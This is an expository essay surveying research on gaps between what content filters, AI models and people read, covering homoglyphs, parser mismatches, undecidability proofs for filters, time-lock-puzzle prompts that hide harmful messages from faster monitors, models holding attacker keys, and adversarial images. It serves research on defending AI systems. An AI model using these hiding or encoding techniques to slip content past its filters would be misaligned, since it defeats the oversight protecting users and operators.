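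### One form for every reader

Homoglyphs and invisible characters work because two different stored texts can produce the same picture. A format could rule this out by meeting three conditions:

1. It allows only a short list of characters, and its font draws each of them differently.
2. It fixes everything else about the display, including size, color, spacing and direction.
3. The person, the filter and the target model all receive the text in this format, and software rejects anything else.

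Under the first two conditions, each picture can come from only one stored text. Under the third, no reader receives a different version. Encoding gaps therefore can't occur. Twenty-six small letters and a space, in black type of one width, would almost do. (Spaces at the end of a line are invisible, so the format would have to ban those too.)

Closing the gap quickly gets harder as the list of characters grows. Adding capitals and digits only takes a font that distinguishes I, l and 1. Adding Russian is harder, because the Russian word *сор* ("litter") looks like the English word *cop*. The font would have to draw one alphabet in an unfamiliar way, or the display would have to label each word's script. Persian requires an invisible non-joiner, and Arabic with numbers runs in two directions on one line. A fixed layout also excludes tables, footnotes and the page breaks that lawyers refer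 to. People might accept these limits for payment orders, but probably not for contracts or newspapers.

Even this format only gives readers the same input. All the letters of *gadren* are on the list, but a small filter may still fail to recognize the word.

### Formats too rich to check

Most systems use richer formats, so different programs may read the same file differently. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, argued that nobody can rule this out in general:

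- A program that accepts input has to recognize which strings are valid and how their parts fit together. A grammar is a set of rules for this.
- When programs exchange messages, security often depends on their interpreting every message alike.
- For simple grammars, an algorithm can decide whether any two describe the same set of strings. For richer ones, no algorithm can do this for every pair.
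- For rich formats, therefore, no general procedure can establish that two programs are safe to combine.

The simple grammars include regular ones, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check, and deterministic context-free ones, which allow nested parts but never require the machine to guess which rule applies. For context-free grammars in general, the question is already undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

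In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Suppose we have a program P and two readers, which are also programs. Reader A displays *tea* for every input. Reader B takes a number, runs P for that many steps, and displays *milk* if P has finished and *tea* if it hasn't. It's easy to compare the two readers on a single input, but they agree on every input exactly when P never finishes. A procedure that could determine whether any two readers agree on every input would therefore also solve Turing's problem, so no such procedure exists.

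Common formats are expressive enough for this to matter. Sassaman and colleagues point out that HTML5 with CSS3, the languages of web pages, can express any computation, and that a PDF can contain JavaScript programs. They also describe how programs can read the same website security certificate differently. In one attack, the applicant put a null character in the middle of the name on a certificate request. The issuing authority read the whole name, which ended in a domain the applicant owned. Some browsers stopped at the null and read only the first part, which was another company's address.

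Adding a monitor doesn't avoid the problem, as Ptacek and Newsham found with network monitors. Sassaman and colleagues explain why the problem is so hard to remove.

Their own answer is to choose simpler formats that require no more computing power than the job needs. *CBCL* (2026) applies this advice to a format for messages between AI agents. *Certified Splitting* (2026) covers tokenizers that always take the longest matching piece and whose pieces are defined by regular grammars. Its procedure either proves that two such tokenizers divide every text the same way or produces a text that they divide differently. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which works differently, so the result doesn't automatically cover them. Web pages, however, have become more complex. HTML5 with CSS can carry out arbitrary computations, which HTML4 couldn't.

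A less demanding approach is to use one program for both readers. Undecidability rules out a procedure that can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they read input the same way. But a particular pair may still be provably equivalent, and a program is always equivalent to itself. If a single extractor supplies both the filter and the target model, they receive the same text. This doesn't help with the human reader, because nobody has a grammar that describes how people read.

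### Judging what a text means

A filter that receives the right text still has to judge it. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two arguments that no filter can always judge it correctly.

The first uses Rice's theorem, by which, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it behaves that way. Language models can write programs, so no filter can correctly judge every possible answer by what it would do when run. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length.

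Their second argument does cover texts of limited length. It has three premises:

- The model can rewrite its answer by any rule the user gives it.
- If a text is forbidden, so is any rewritten version that the user can turn back into the original.
- The user may know a reversible rule that the filter doesn't know.

It follows that the filter must forbid every text or none. The earlier word game illustrates the proof. Suppose *garden* is forbidden and *picnic* is allowed. Two players may have secretly agreed to swap the two words. *Picnic* would then mean *garden*, so by the second premise the filter must forbid it too. Players could have made such an agreement about any allowed text, so if the filter forbids one text, it must forbid them all.

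This sets a very strict standard, because a text fails if anyone might hold the key to a hidden meaning. A human censor couldn't meet it either. A practical filter only has to make harmful answers rare, and the theorem gives no limit on how rare they can be. The theorem also doesn't cover input filters, which may receive the user's request for an encoded answer. But if the request contains instructions that work like a program, predicting their effect can be undecidable. Glukhov and colleagues mention one reliable solution, returning only answers from a pre-approved list, but it would make most chat assistants useless.

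*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) treats a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts. A perfect filter blocks all of these and passes everything else. The paper proves that if a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if an algorithm can determine whether the policy forbids any given text.

If an algorithm can decide whether the policy forbids any given text, that algorithm can serve as the filter. The converse also holds. Suppose someone has a perfect filter and wants to know whether the policy forbids a certain text. They can search through prompts and random choices until the model produces the text, then see whether the filter blocks it. This procedure decides the policy. If no algorithm can decide the policy, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts.

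A ban on listed phrases is decidable, so a filter can enforce it perfectly. If answers have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists for any policy, because the forbidden texts form a finite list. But for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce that list for every maximum length.

A filter can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely in use. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. It passes the permitted texts in a large finite set that covers nearly all use, and blocks everything else. The proof shows that this filter exists but gives no general way to find it. It also assumes that nobody chooses texts to defeat the filter.

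For texts of limited length, Amer and colleagues find a perfect filter and Glukhov and colleagues find none, because they use different policies. Amer and colleagues treat a text as forbidden or not, whoever receives it. Under the policy Glukhov and colleagues use, the answer depends on what the recipient can decode, so the impossibility comes from a reading gap between the filter and the recipient.

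Actions are easier to control than meanings. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on particular actions if it observes every action and can stop each one in time. The monitor doesn't have to interpret the text that led to the action.

### Filters with less time than the model

A perfect filter might exist but take too long to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study this problem with time-lock puzzles in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Anyone can quickly lock a message in such a puzzle, but opening it takes a long series of calculations. Each calculation needs the result of the one before, so using many computers at once doesn't help.

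Their main theorem applies to any source of harmless prompts that is varied enough. If time-lock puzzles exist, then for some model there is a source of harmful prompts that no filter significantly faster than the model can distinguish from the harmless ones.

The proof relies on the many arbitrary choices in ordinary writing, such as whether to write *big* or *large*. These choices look random to an outsider, and they still look random when a locked message determines them, unless the reader can open the lock. The prompt therefore reads like harmless text. The model can run long enough to open the lock and act on the message, but the filter can't.

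Ball and colleagues prove similar results for stronger filters. For each row of the table, there is a model for which no filter of the kind described can tell harmful from harmless. "Any practical amount" means computing time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

| What the filter checks | Its computing time | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much less than the model's | Time-lock puzzles exist |
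| Prompts | Any practical amount | The model shares a secret key with the attacker, and some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Prompts | Any practical amount | The model has a public key for receiving encrypted messages, and public-key encryption is secure |
| Answers, together with their prompts | Any practical amount, even more than the model's | Time-lock puzzles exist, and harm depends on something locked inside the answer |

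These theorems show only that some models are impossible to protect this way. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof is contrived, since it looks for locked messages in its prompts and obeys them. But they argue that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, including one on the Ethereum network in 2016 that cost over $60 million. Language models already show a much milder version of the imbalance. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 read text full of invisible characters far better when given time to think.

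If the filter has as much time as the model, the main theorem no longer applies, because the filter could open the lock too. The second and third rows still apply, but they require a model that helps attackers by holding a key. Such a model would be sabotaged or deceptive, whereas most reading gaps involve a model that is merely easy to mislead. An operator could also give the target model no more time than the filter, but the model's answers would be worse. Sending only suspicious messages to a slower filter wouldn't stop these prompts, because they don't look suspicious.

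Ball and colleagues doubt that it is practical to use a filter as capable as the model it protects. Someone would have to make sure the filter itself is safe, and the operator might as well use it in place of the model. This objection is weaker when the filter only reads and classifies, since a faulty classifier can do less damage than a faulty system that writes and acts.

The result for answers depends on harm that no efficient reader can detect. Ball and colleagues note that when harm is easy to recognize, an output filter is easy to build. If the danger lies in what an answer tells a person, the person has to be able to read it, and a good filter probably can too. Harm that only appears later is harder to filter, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company turn away certain kinds of client.

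They also consider filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. Some watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks in a text, can survive certain edits. A harmful message can survive the same edits, so a rewriting filter would have to change the text more thoroughly.

All of these filters work from outside the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety needs access to the model's internals. But their theorems leave open whether a filter that reads the model's internal activity could succeed.

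### Patterns that people don't use

A person and a model can also receive the same pixels and rely on different patterns in them. Training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the right answer, including patterns people can't see. An accurate model may therefore depend on details that could be changed without people noticing.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) found evidence that this happens. The paper studied adversarial examples, pictures with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. In one experiment, the researchers altered pictures so that a classifier mistook a dog for a cat, for example, and then labeled each picture with the mistake. To a person, the labels were wrong. Yet a new classifier trained only on these pictures did well on ordinary photographs, so the small changes must have contained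 real information about cats. Classifiers trained on pictures with such patterns removed were harder to fool but less accurate.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether using these patterns is a mistake, since they help to classify new pictures. The answer hardly matters to a moderator, who needs to know what people will read in a picture. These patterns also don't explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the patterns from blind spots in one particular trained model, which might be possible to fix without losing useful information.

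In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested the opposite kind of mismatch, in which a model treats two inputs as equal and people don't. They started with random noise and adjusted it until it produced almost the same response in one stage of a network as a real picture did. They then asked people to sort the resulting images into 16 categories, such as animals and vehicles.

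People could recognize many of the pictures matched at early stages of the network. They did little better than guessing on pictures matched at the last stages, many of which looked like noise, although the model recognized them as well as the originals. All ten standard vision models in the main experiments showed this pattern, and so did two models that recognize spoken words. Training models on adversarial examples made the matched pictures easier for people to recognize, but never as easy as real ones.

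Much of the mismatch was specific to each model. When people couldn't recognize a picture made for one model, other models usually couldn't either. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that pictures matched to several models at once can be recognizable to people. A filter that combines several different models might therefore make fewer errors of this kind, though neither study tested filters.

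### Small changes that also affect people

People aren't entirely immune to the changes that fool machines. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed 38 people altered pictures very briefly. The participants chose between the true category and the one the alteration had led the machine to assign. Their error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher than when the same alteration was applied upside down.

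Brief viewing makes any picture harder to recognize, so the researchers ran three more experiments with nearly 400 people each and no time limit. Participants saw two altered copies of one picture and chose, for example, the more catlike one, sometimes when the picture showed something else entirely. They chose the copy that the machine also scored as more catlike roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and this bias grew with the size of the changes.

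The effect is real but small. The same changes can make a machine confident that an elephant is a clock, while people still see the elephant. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on how much human and machine perception have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often predict the label a machine would give. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines fell to near chance once the researchers controlled the choice of pictures and answers, and that people had often guessed from superficial features such as color.

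### Have larger models moved closer to people?

The answer depends on what researchers compare. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) evaluated over 600 vision models. As models got larger, their behavior kept getting closer to that of primates, but their match with brain activity leveled off. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. On three benchmarks, similarity to primate vision stopped improving, and in some cases declined, as models reached or passed human accuracy. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) also found that larger models matched human perception of image distortions less closely.

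A model can match human accuracy while making quite different mistakes. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model errors on distorted pictures of objects. Models trained on both pictures and language made the most consistently humanlike errors, but no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes. They generated 1,008 pictures on which two such classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. On pictures designed to make it disagree with another model, each of the four main classifiers predicted people's choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The majority choice of other people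 predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

That is a harsh test, because the researchers searched for each classifier's disagreements. But 17 classifiers that played no part in making the pictures also agreed with individual participants less often than participants agreed with each other, at 67.3% of the time on average compared with 81.3%. Making a model hard to fool with small changes therefore doesn't make it see as people do. The human figure also limits what any model could achieve, since people differ among themselves.

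Most of these experiments used objects and animals, so they are imperfect evidence about reading, but tests with text also show large differences. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) reports that cutting or overlapping characters sharply reduced models' accuracy, while people could still read them. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) put one text in sharp outlines over another in soft shading. People read both. At high resolution, most of the six commercial models read the outlined text almost as well as people but almost never read all of the shaded text. The models could read the shaded text when the researchers shrank the images, so, as with the photographs from the moderation system, they had missed text that they were able to read.

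Other differences come from how people look at a picture. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave models tasks that require looking at an image repeatedly, such as counting the separate connected pieces in it. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Both companies have released newer models since. Models have improved much more at describing everyday scenes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found that recent models made fewer errors of every kind, but sometimes relied on different parts of the picture than people did.

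In one respect, progress has made machine reading more like human reading and less accurate. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested how 15 systems transcribe altered words in English, Chinese and Korean. Traditional OCR never replaced an altered word with the original. Most vision-language models did so for a substantial share of the words, and general-purpose models were more prone to it than those specialized for OCR. People make the same correction when they read *rscheearch* as *research*.

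Correcting words while reading could be useful in a filter that checks what a person will understand, provided the person would make the same corrections. It is a fault in a filter that protects a program, because the program may act on the exact characters.
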